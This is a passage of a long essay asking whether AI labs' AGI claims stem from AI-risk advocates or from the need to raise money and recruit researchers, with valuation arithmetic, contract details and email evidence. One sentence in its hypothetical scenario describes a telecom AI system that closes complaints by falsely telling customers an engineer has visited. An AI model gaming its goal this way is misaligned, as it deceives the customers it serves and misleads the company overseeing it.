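The labs form a chain, since OpenAI was partly an answer to DeepMind's new owner and Anthropic's founders came out of OpenAI. So if the advocates had been absent, the effects would have piled up. Suppose DeepMind had a 60% chance of finding money without them. Suppose OpenAI had a 40% chance if DeepMind existed and none otherwise, and Anthropic had a 30% chance if OpenAI existed and none otherwise. Then:

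- DeepMind: 60%
- OpenAI: 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%
- Anthropic: 0.24 × 0.3 = about 7%

These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones would make Anthropic the least likely of the three.

The chance that *somebody* would have founded an AGI lab could still have been high. If ten other teams each had a 20% chance of starting one, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Even at 20% each, the true figure would be lower, because all ten would have met the same sceptical investors, so if one failed the others probably would too. It may therefore be true both that OpenAI would not exist without Yudkowsky and that some company would be promising AGI by now anyway.

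### How much sooner

People in the AI safety movement have argued about their own part in this, often with regret. Some believe that their movement, along with effective altruists and the *rationalists* (people who gathered around Yudkowsky's writing about how to think clearly), played a substantial part in founding all three labs and greatly affected when advanced AI would arrive. Some would prefer that none of the three labs existed.

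On this view, early help from the movement gave a head start to companies that wanted to build general intelligence, when most firms only wanted better ways to do particular tasks. Their success made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training one general model, which would otherwise have looked like chasing science fiction. That spending led to earlier improvements in chips and algorithms.

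Guesses about the size of the effect vary enormously. Some put it at about five years and others at ten to forty, while some think there is only a 3% chance that it exceeded a decade. The main argument for a small number is that computers would have become cheaper anyway. Gamers would still have bought graphics cards, which also happen to be good at training neural networks, and researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun would still have been working on those networks. If the price of computing falls by 25% a year, an invented but not absurd rate, then:

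cost after *t* years = starting cost × 0.75ᵗ

An experiment that costs $100 million today would cost about $24 million after five years and under $6 million after ten. Eventually a curious team could afford it without convincing anyone that AGI was coming. That team would also start with better hardware and could catch up quickly. On this argument, even a ten-year head start might bring AGI forward by less than four years.

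A delay of that kind would be evidence against the strong version of the incentives view, which also covers when companies made their claims, but not against the medium version. The debate is mostly about how quickly the technology developed, though, and companies could have built the same technology on the same schedule but described it quite differently.

### A world where nobody says "general"

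The movement has also produced a fictional history of such a world. It begins with the large assumption that Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist in this history.

In a scenario without AI risk advocates, neural networks still arrive. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeds, but companies take years longer to buy the chips and refit their data centres. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research. They use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to direct traffic and run advertising auctions. There is no televised Go match with a computer player. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, comes out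 of work on machine translation, and engineers adopt it because it is easy to run on many chips at once.

In 2021 cloud providers release the first large language models with about as little fuss as a new storage product. They charge by the amount of text and leave customers to deal with any rude output. During the pandemic, purchasing departments find that a model whose training data includes the supplier's manual can bargain better than a typical employee. Vendors promote the product as an undramatic way to save money. By 2023 the market has split between businesses, which want reliability, and hobbyists, who adapt small free models. For a fee, vendors will "align" a model, meaning they make it sound like the customer's brand.

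In 2025 a telecom company's system learns to close complaints by falsely telling customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises, and its suppliers sell it better monitoring. Governments regulate one accident at a time. Vendors avoid the word "safety" and advertise "variance control". Large firms finally notice how much models improve with size, and by 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on them, mostly from their own profits and with little publicity. Progress is slower at first but then very fast, and by 2028, when people start to worry about losing control, it may be too late.

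This scenario, the replies to it and the estimates of lost years are arguments rather than data, because nobody has observed a world without risk advocates. The scenario does show that one can at least imagine a large AI industry that uses dull language, and anyone who thinks AGI rhetoric was inevitable has to explain why such an industry could not have developed.

The story's conclusion depends much on its assumptions, though. A world without risk advocates would still contain Hassabis, who wanted to build intelligence in 1994, and Thiel, who was impatient for the Singularity. The story assumes that nobody takes AGI seriously, so nobody in it promises AGI to investors. It also removes most of the commercial incentive, because its AI developers are rich companies that pay for their own research. They never have to persuade outsiders to invest billions of dollars in something that doesn't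 exist yet, whereas OpenAI did. A fairer test would keep the start-ups that need outside money and remove only the advocates.

### Ideas that were already around

Some people hold a version of the mixed view: they accept that the advocates had influence but doubt that their absence would have changed much. One guess is that without the advocates, the world in 2025 would have looked broadly like ours, perhaps six months to a year behind, with different people and companies in the lead, less attention to doom and less work on *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

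The reasoning is that the idea of thinking machines was already familiar. Philosophy students read about them in introductory courses, science fiction was full of them, and the chess computer Deep Blue had been front-page news. People in technology also knew Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had both used such trends to predict when computers would match people. A programmer who watched neural networks improve in the 2010s could have made grand predictions without reading Bostrom. Somebody else would also have made similar introductions between founders and investors, perhaps a bit later.

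The advocates drew on the same material. New Statesman (2025) describes the young Yudkowsky as ecstatic about the superhuman intelligence he read about in the work of the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and his fears came later. Lawfare also treats Vinge's idea of the Singularity as a shared inspiration among people who came to believe in AGI. Larry Page had another source in his father, who studied neural networks in the 1960s. According to Hodson, Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

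People like Page and Hassabis fit neither of the two main views very well. They wanted to build thinking machines before anyone had shown that it would pay, and they didn't need a risk advocate to suggest it. Their enthusiasm alone would probably have produced some AGI rhetoric.

However, an idea can be familiar for decades without attracting money. The investors who turned Hassabis down in 2010 had presumably heard of Deep Blue and seen films about robots. Defenders of the quiet scenario make a similar point about solar power, which they say languished for a couple of decades because there was too little excitement and demand. They also think founders matter. If Microsoft and Facebook had led the field, they might have had little reason to concentrate on language models, and would probably have adopted fewer of the advocates' ideas about risk.

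OpenAI is a hard case for the mixed view, because Musk's fear of AI played such a large part in its origin that one could almost say the risk movement created the company. The movement influenced Musk directly. Tegmark, who had persuaded him to give the $10 million, described OpenAI's founding in a 2017 book as good news for the cause.

But AI risk advocates may have helped without being necessary. In a market economy, rivals tend to appear once one company leads in an important technology, so DeepMind would probably have faced one eventually. The rival's founders would have wanted to think well of themselves, so they would have claimed a noble purpose, such as stopping one firm from getting all the power. A billionaire like Musk might have needed a different pitch. Altman's May 2015 email, about making sure that someone other than Google developed advanced AI first, could have been written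 almost unchanged without the advocates.

However, this argument makes a large concession, because the question is whether companies would have made the *same* claims, and a lab that raised money on a different pitch would have made different ones. For example, a founder worried about monopoly has reason to warn the public about Google, but not about extinction.

Mallaby also leans towards the view that a race to build AGI was inevitable. *Book review* doubts this, and argues that the biography's evidence points to Musk and Altman setting off the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China. If two men's quarrels and ambitions mattered that much, the content of the rhetoric could easily have depended on what they had read.

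### Where the views part

The three views disagree on points that evidence could in principle settle.

| Point of disagreement | Incentives view | Mixed view | Advocates view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would investors and researchers have responded to AGI claims without risk advocates? | Yes, once labs needed large sums | Yes, but probably later | Too few to build an industry on |
| Do comparable firms with no links to the advocates talk this way? | Yes | They make grand claims with other content | They mostly sell savings and convenience |
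| Which framings needed a specific source? | None | Extinction and alignment | Extinction, alignment and perhaps AGI as a company's goal |

The sale of DeepMind gives each side some support on the question of investors. In 2010 Hassabis struggled to raise £2 million. In January 2014 Google paid $600 million for the company, and Facebook had offered more. Hassabis turned Facebook down because he thought its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. So a buyer who was not especially excited about AI would have paid more than one who was, which suggests that by 2014 a good AI team could attract hundreds of millions of dollars whether or not the buyer believed in AGI.

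That makes the advocates' help most important in the four years before the sale, when DeepMind had little to show. Later funders were not necessarily drawn by the talk of AGI. Facebook's bid fits the quiet scenario rather well, since it shows that a large company was willing to buy AI research without much interest in the story that came with it. It is also hard to say what won over the 2018 investors whose interest Brockman reported to Musk. By then DeepMind's program had beaten a Go champion in front of 280 million viewers and *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller, either of which could have made AGI sound less absurd.

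The same difficulty applies to researchers. DeepMind attracted talented people to a goal that much of the field then considered heretical, but it also offered them good pay and freedom from academic pressures. To separate these causes, one would need to find people who responded to an AGI pitch before the famous results and had no contact with the advocates. Thiel doesn't qualify because he was funding the advocates' conference, even though he didn't share their fears.

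Even people who think a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would resemble ours expect it would have less talk of doom, and on this they agree with the advocates view. Only the strong version of the incentives view holds that companies would have warned of extinction just as they did.

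## Whether AGI claims raise money

In May 2019, Sam Altman admitted to an audience in San Francisco that he did not know how OpenAI would earn revenue. He said that once the company had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to pay investors back. When people laughed, he told them that was all right, but that he really did expect it to happen.

Microsoft invested $1 billion two months later. In October, Altman said that OpenAI would probably need “more capital than any non-profit has ever raised” (Vanian 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). For comparison, the charity United Way was raising $4.6 billion a year.

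The incentives view holds only if promising AGI brings in money that a less exciting promise would not. The fact that OpenAI both talked about AGI and raised money is not enough to establish this.

### Why investors pay for long shots

A venture investor who buys part of a young company can lose only what she puts in, but her possible gain has no limit. Suppose one company has a 60% chance of tripling her money, a second has a 2% chance of returning 200 times her money, and each otherwise returns nothing. On average, she gets back 1.8 times her stake from the first and 4 times from the second. The second will probably fail, but it is the better bet for someone who can make many such bets. If she makes fifty of them and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

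Those numbers are invented, but real venture returns are similarly lopsided. The investment firm Correlation Ventures looked at more than 21,000 American financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that about 65% lost money, while about 4% returned at least ten times the amount invested.

Founders have a reason to talk about how large the payoff could be. A founder who claims a 60% chance of success will have to show investors some customers. A claimed 2% chance of changing the world is much harder to argue with, because an investor who thinks the chance is 1% will still be interested.

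OpenAI's 2019 investment terms partly followed this logic. They limited its first investors to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the non-profit. With a return of 100 times, a 1% chance of success is enough to break even on average, ignoring the wait. The limit made sense only if the founders thought larger returns were possible, or wanted investors to think so. But OpenAI also advised investors to treat their money “in the spirit of a donation”, because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. This advice suggests that raising money was not the only purpose of its AGI claims.

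### What a chance of AGI adds to the price

By autumn 2026 OpenAI was looking for at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to press reports that SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* relays. Suppose that OpenAI's ordinary business, selling chatbots and coding tools, is worth $600 billion, and that the company would be worth $10 trillion if it built AGI. Both figures are made up. If *p* is the chance of AGI, then in trillions of dollars:

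price = *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 0.6

A price of $1.4 trillion implies that *p* is (1.4 − 0.6) ÷ (10 − 0.6), or about 8.5%. If an executive raises an investor's estimate of *p* from 5% to 10%, the company becomes worth $470 billion more to that investor, with no change to the product. That increase is more than half of OpenAI's valuation in March 2026.

This calculation leaves out time and dilution. If AGI is ten years away and investors want a 15% annual return, $10 trillion then is worth about $2.5 trillion now. Dilution occurs when a company keeps selling new shares to pay for computers, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the prize. The table assumes that the $600 billion already allows for both.

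| What the investor takes into account | AGI outcome, in today's money, for today's shareholders | Chance of AGI needed to justify $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 trillion | 8.5% |
| A ten-year wait | $2.5 trillion | 43% |
| A ten-year wait, and dilution that leaves them 60% | $1.5 trillion | 91% |

These two ordinary corrections raise the chance of success an investor needs from modest to nearly certain. An investor could justify accepting lower odds by assuming a larger or earlier payoff, and executives forecast both.

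Extinction differs from other risks, such as a rival building AGI first or a government taking control of the technology, because an investor choosing between assets can ignore any future in which none of them pays. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone. A warning of extinction may therefore put shareholders off less than a warning about something like a patent dispute.

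OpenAI ended up raising about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which in this example implies a 6.9% chance of AGI. That figure doesn't show what investors believe, because someone who thinks the ordinary business is worth $1.25 trillion could pay that price without expecting AGI.

Anthropic's first day on the stock market shows the problem. The company sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting every share it may have to issue. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that trading began about a third higher the next day. With the same invented outcomes, the implied chance of AGI rose overnight from under 10% to 15%, though nobody had learned anything new about AGI.

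### Raising money without a product

Safe Superintelligence is about the closest investors have come to funding a company solely for its promise of superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. They said they would sell nothing before their first product, a safe superintelligence. In September, with about ten employees, they raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 they reportedly raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. If the company's ordinary business is worth nothing and success would be worth the same hypothetical $10 trillion, that valuation requires only a 0.3% chance of success.

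The company had no revenue to explain these sums, but it had Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet and had been OpenAI's chief scientist. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019), Altman said that great venture investors don't know the future, but find and back talented, original people. An investor who followed that principle might have backed Sutskever whatever he promised to build. His investors could also hope to sell the team. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025, and then hired Gross.

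The company is also poor evidence about a world without risk advocates, since Sutskever shares their fears and put "safe" in its name. It shows that some investors will now fund a promise of superintelligence, but they may do so only because people have spent two decades making the idea sound serious.

Anthropic's pitch from early 2023 is better documented because TechCrunch obtained the slides. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. It wrote that such models could “begin to automate large portions of the economy” and that companies that trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic raised $450 million that May. At the time, it let only selected users try its chatbot, Claude, as Vox notes in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. It released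 Claude 2, which anyone could use, in July.

Anthropic made this ambitious pitch when it had little to sell. But the published passages are about automation and beating rivals, and could have come from a company that made no claims about AGI. They support the weak version of the incentives view more than the medium one. It is also hard to attribute the money to the pitch, because ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and investors were very eager to own something like it.

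### What a label is worth

Economists have measured how a fashionable name can affect a company's share price. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 listed companies that changed to an internet-style name in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than the general movement of the market would have predicted. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as those that did a lot.

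The dot-com name changes are strong evidence that investors will pay for a word, but weaker evidence about AGI. Everybody could see that the internet existed in 1998, which isn't true of AGI today. People also bought and sold dot-com shares in a bubble, often without much research, whereas the backers of a frontier lab can spend months questioning its engineers. Cooper, Rau and other colleagues found in 2005 that companies gained by dropping the dot-com label after the crash.

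For *The State of AI 2019*, the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI was important to what they sold. Yet companies with the AI label attracted 15% to 50% more money per funding round than other software companies.

The label may not account for all of that premium, because companies were not labelled at random, and those that really used AI may have had better staff or faster growth. In many cases a third party, such as a website that lists start-ups, had applied the label, so not all of the 40% were pretending to use AI.

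Even if the whole premium came from the word "AI", that would count slightly against the medium version of the incentives view. These start-ups sold things like fraud detection and did not need to promise AGI. If "AI" was enough to get an extra 50%, founders had less reason to promise more. Labs that reject talk of AGI have also raised large sums. A better test would show investors the same business plan with and without a promise of AGI.

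### What Microsoft was afraid of

The promise of AGI did not always make it easy to raise money. Hassabis struggled to raise money with it in 2010. OpenAI's donors pledged $1 billion in December 2015, but OpenAI later said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

Microsoft's investment changed this, and Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft has made some of Microsoft's internal discussions public. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) describes an email thread from August 2017 to January 2018. Microsoft had already sold OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Altman now wanted about $300 million worth, mainly to train a program to play the video game Dota 2 in teams of five. He told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that the work would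 probably lead to major breakthroughs in AI.

Nadella wrote to colleagues that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. He had heard that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was close to big AGI breakthroughs. Harry Shum, another executive, replied that he had visited OpenAI about a year before and “was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI”. The executives also complained that Microsoft was getting little publicity from the arrangement and no access to the technology.

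Microsoft executives were still reluctant to let OpenAI go. Jason Zander's "worst case scenario" was that OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud, criticise Microsoft in public, and then produce a big innovation that Amazon would share in.

AGI talk did reach Microsoft, but the people best placed to judge it were not convinced. They stayed interested because they saw a small chance of a large loss to a competitor. They reasoned as venture investors do about unlikely but large gains, except that they wanted to avoid a loss. AGI rhetoric may have strengthened this reasoning, because a company that might achieve something enormous is frightening to lose even if it probably won't succeed. But Zander wrote only of “some big new innovation”, and a lab with good engineers and a less ambitious goal could have worried him just as much.

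Google seems to have been Microsoft's larger worry by 2019. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates a few weeks before the company invested in OpenAI that he had become "very, very worried" when he saw how far ahead Google was in training models. In April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, Nadella did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to an email from the trial reported by GeekWire. IBM had helped make Microsoft rich by using Microsoft's software in the first IBM PCs.

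Scott had also wondered in March 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its plans for a commercial arm. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its staff could build a closed, for-profit one on top of it. If he was right, the early donors gave their money for openness and public benefit, and would not have given it for a purely commercial promise of AGI.

GeekWire cautions that the exhibits in one batch of these emails are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. A Microsoft executive who believed in AGI may also have said so in a meeting rather than in an email. Still, in the emails we have, Microsoft's leaders talk much more about Amazon, Google and IBM than about AGI.

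### Contracts that put a price on AGI

Companies have also written AGI into contracts, where a loose claim can be expensive. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had a clause that would restrict its access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. So, in contrast to the valuation example above, Microsoft was paying for the technology OpenAI developed before AGI, not for AGI itself.

Microsoft may have accepted this because it thought AGI so unlikely that the exclusion didn't matter, which would fit the emails, or because it wanted OpenAI's nearer-term products enough to put up with the exclusion. Neither explanation suggests that Microsoft invested for the promise of AGI. The clause made investing in OpenAI less attractive, so it is better evidence that the founders believed their claims about AGI than that they made them to raise money.

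The reported definition of AGI as $100 billion in profits changed the term's meaning from what a machine can do to how much money it makes. Under that definition, an excellent advertising business could qualify, and a machine as clever as any scientist could fall short if it cost too much to run. In June 2026, eighteen months after Altman claimed to know how to build AGI, OpenAI was nowhere near that profit figure. *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the company as not close to profitability and likely to burn through more than $100 billion by 2029.

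In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal. The new terms required an independent panel of experts to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the deal again, so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on progress towards AGI. Microsoft had evidently come to see the old AGI clause as a threat, either because AGI seemed more likely or because OpenAI's board might announce it too early.

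Amazon, by contrast, seems to have made AGI a reason to pay. When it agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, it held back $35 billion until OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information reported that these could include either a stock market listing or AGI. If so, OpenAI has a direct financial reason to say it has reached AGI. But a listing would also release the money, and OpenAI has much more control over whether it lists.

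### Valuations after the word faded

OpenAI's valuation nearly tripled between its funding rounds of March 2025 and March 2026, although Altman dismissed the term "AGI" in between. If investors were paying for the promise of AGI, companies whose executives stopped making it should have found it harder to raise money, but OpenAI does not seem to have.

However, executives had partly replaced "AGI" with "superintelligence". In June 2025 Altman called OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else". A month later Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" to users of Meta's products. The decline in uses of "AGI" may therefore not mean that executives made fewer claims about machines that outdo people.

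It is easier to see what investors were paying for at Anthropic, because the company has published or leaked so many revenue figures. The table shows its valuation divided by its annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year.

| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61 billion | $1.4 billion | 44 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | About $50 billion, expected that summer | 19 |
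| November 2026, at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

The first row uses figures from Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). The May 2026 valuation comes from Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, and the revenue for that month comes from Fortune (2026). The revenue in the last row is four times the third-quarter revenue in The Tech Portal's report.

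Between March 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about 16-fold and its revenue about 36-fold, so revenue growth can account for the whole increase in valuation. Investors were paying less than half as much for each dollar of revenue as before. This is roughly what one would expect if labs raise money on claims about the future when they are young and on sales when they are older, but the ratio of valuation to revenue falls for most companies as they grow, whatever they say about the future.

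Amodei also remained outspoken during this period. He told Big Technology that he had wanted to speak “more forcefully, more publicly” as more powerful systems came closer, and he predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. He kept promising AGI, whatever he called it, so we can't tell from Anthropic's case what would have happened to its valuation if he had stopped.

In an interview summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he gave another explanation for the sales, arguing that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same thing. If he is right, Anthropic's safety work earns money from customers who may not care about AGI.

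### What Anthropic told the stock market

A company going public in the United States can be held liable for predictions in its prospectus, because the law that protects many other corporate forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Courts are still fairly forgiving of forecasts that come with specific warnings, so bold predictions and long lists of risks tend to appear together.

Anthropic kept the bold predictions in its IPO filing. The filing describes "Powerful AI", which "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*. Such a system would control laboratory equipment and robots, and work for weeks with little or no human help. That meets most definitions of AGI and exceeds some. Anthropic also cites an estimate that AI will have a total economic effect of $22.5 trillion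 by 2031, and tells investors that this is probably too low, as Mint reports in *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Even if the whole effect came within five years, it would be under 4% of world output over that period, so the estimate is modest compared with the description of the technology.

Anthropic's prospectus is a good counterexample to the idea, suggested by OpenAI's announcements, that a lab talks less about AGI as its sales grow. Anthropic had taken in $33 billion in nine months. Yet by thezvi's reading, its core business plan is to "close the loop", which means having its AI systems improve their successors, and it says that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If revenue made such claims unnecessary, Anthropic should have stopped making them by now.

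Anthropic worded its warnings more cautiously. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* reports that Anthropic describes policymakers, regulators, researchers and people inside the company as concerned about significant risks to humanity. That wording is hard to sue over, because it only reports that people are worried. Anthropic also presents disaster as an ordinary business risk. In a passage quoted by Boston 25 News in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it says a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that “could adversely affect our business”.

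Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the risks it disclosed. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, describes Anthropic as asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. After the filing became public, Anthropic raised the price above its planned range of $70 to $78 and sold about 980 million shares instead of 825 million. But in early October there was talk in the market of a $2 trillion valuation, well above the one implied by the offer price, and there is no way to know how the sale would have gone without the grand claims.

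Some buyers had a simpler reason to invest, because they could profit even if nobody ever builds AGI. Alongside the public sale, Anthropic raised $26 billion from a group that included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computers. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, so part of what these companies invested may come back to them as sales.

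Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion, about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The promise is a costly signal that its managers must expect the business to grow enormously, though they need not expect AGI.

Lenders seem less impressed by Anthropic than shareholders are. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi puts the yield on its junior debt at about 8.5%. A lender gets the same interest whether Anthropic builds AGI or only a good coding assistant, so she has no reason to pay extra for the chance of AGI and good reason to worry about whether the company can meet its commitments. This contrast is consistent with shareholders paying for a small chance of a huge return, but it would also fit any fast-growing company with large commitments, including one that had never mentioned AGI.

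OpenAI's equivalent filing is still private. The company submitted a draft confidentially in May 2026, and Altman has since ruled out a listing before 2027. OpenAI must publish the filing at least 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors.

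## Whether AGI claims attract researchers

In April 2018 the Canadian lab Element AI estimated that 22,000 people worldwide could do serious AI research, about twice as many as a year earlier. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reports that thousands of companies wanted to hire them. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and the best-known researchers earned millions. OpenAI was still a non-profit and had no shares to offer. If talk of AGI helped it hire these people anyway, a lab has a commercial reason to talk about AGI even when it isn't trying to attract investors.

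### How a mission can replace pay

People often accept less money for work they care about, so a lab with an attractive mission can pay below the market rate. An unusual mission also affects who joins, because it appeals mostly to people who already believe in it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher has an outside offer of $3 million a year and would give up $1.2 million a year to work on AGI. She will accept anything above $1.8 million, so she takes a lab's offer of $2 million. A colleague with the same outside offer who thinks AGI is nonsense turns the lab down. Now suppose the lab needs 50 people and can choose from 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are like her and the rest are like her colleague.

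| | Lab offers $2 million | Lab offers just over $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts | The 100 believers | All 1,000 |
| Yearly cost of fifty hires | $100 million | Just over $150 million |
| Believers among the fifty, if the lab picks at random from those who accept | 50 | About 5 |

The mission saves the lab $50 million a year. It also fills the lab with people who believe in it, even though nobody has asked candidates what they believe. These employees are hard to poach because a rival without such a mission would have to offer each of them more than $3.2 million.

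The saving also makes the mission expensive to abandon. If the lab's managers lost interest in AGI and said so, they would have to raise everyone's pay to $3 million or lose their staff. A lab that has hired this way therefore has a reason to keep talking about AGI, whatever first led it to do so.

### OpenAI's pitch

Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that the pitch to OpenAI's first recruits was “just come build AGI”. He said it worked because the idea was heretical, which put off senior experts in the field and left a small group of talented young people who wanted to work together. *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) reports from the same interview that Altman considered the goal “cancelable” in 2014, and that people were afraid to talk to him because of it. In a June 2025 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that 99% of the world thought OpenAI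 was crazy but the goal resonated with the other 1%.

A pitch that appealed to only 1% of researchers may have been enough for OpenAI. If there were 11,000 capable researchers in 2017, as Element AI's estimate implies, 1% of them would be 110 people, more than twice the 52 employees OpenAI had in 2016. Google needed far more researchers and could not have staffed its labs with a pitch that put off 99% of the field.

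Altman was describing events from a decade earlier, and the story flatters him. But Brockman gives a similar account in *My path to OpenAI*, written about a year after he left the payments company Stripe. When he asked Altman what the planned lab was for, Altman replied, “To build safe human-level AI”. Brockman thought very few people would have had the audacity to say this, and decided on the spot that Altman was the right partner. He concluded that announcing a bold goal is sometimes enough to get the right people to join. Unlike Altman's version of the pitch, Brockman's includes the word “safe”.

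*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders planned OpenAI's public launch around recruitment. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that the announcement mostly needed to appeal to the research community, “or at least the subset we want to hire”. He wanted OpenAI to look like a neutral group that cared about humanity winning. Musk preferred to write for the general public and add a longer version for recruits. He also wanted to announce $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Three days before the launch he wrote, “The whole point of this release is to attract top talent.” MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reports that the launch coincided with the year's biggest technical conference on AI.

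Musk admitted in his draft that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", and said the founders hoped that the goal and the structure mattered most to the best in the field. In the published statement, OpenAI (2015) kept the hope but replaced the line about pay with "the work is difficult". The statement is also less heretical than the pitch Altman remembers. It says that human-level AI is hard to predict, and gives more space to OpenAI's non-profit status and its plan to publish research. Altman was bolder in private, telling Musk in June 2015 that the mission would be "to create the first general AI".

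OpenAI's openness was also partly a way to recruit researchers. In January 2016 somebody emailed Musk a blog post and warned him that releasing AI research to everyone could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy “for recruitment purposes”. Researchers wanted an employer that shared its work, and for the time being the founders put that ahead of the warning about AI risk.

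### What the recruits gave up

The emails also show how much pay some recruits were asked to give up. In a February 2016 email to Musk about salaries, Brockman listed what rivals were paying.

| Researcher | What a rival paid or offered, per year | OpenAI's terms, in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million, a verbal offer from Facebook's AI lab | $275,000 |
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 after bargaining | $275,000 |
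| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock | $275,000 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $300,000, including a target bonus |

The terms for the first three also included a stake in start-ups funded by Y Combinator, worth roughly another $260,000 by Brockman's conversion. Even so, Zaremba accepted less than half of what Facebook had offered him, which is strong evidence that something other than money attracted him. Schulman, however, gave up little or nothing.

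The other two cases give less support to the idea that a mission can replace pay. Brockman wrote that Tulloch was close to saying yes but worried about the pay cut, and Tulloch stayed at Facebook. Goodfellow did join, but Metz reports that OpenAI paid him more than $800,000 for 2016, including a signing bonus, even though he only started in March. He went back to Google after eleven months.

Sutskever seems to have made the largest sacrifice. OpenAI paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016, and he said that he had turned down several times as much elsewhere. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had declined $6 million a year from Google (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). That would be a pay cut of about two-thirds. But he also estimated that his stake in OpenAI was now worth about $7 billion. He could hardly have counted on this in 2015, when OpenAI was a non-profit.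 Anyone who joins a frontier lab today knows that people like him became rich, so accepting a lower salary is no longer good evidence of a sacrifice.

OpenAI's founders used money as well as the mission to keep researchers. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer. He thought his recruits were all motivated by the mission, but he still asked Musk whether he could raise their pay. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each recruit's pay by $100,000 a year and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of “financial return 2-3 years down the line” had been driving their decisions.

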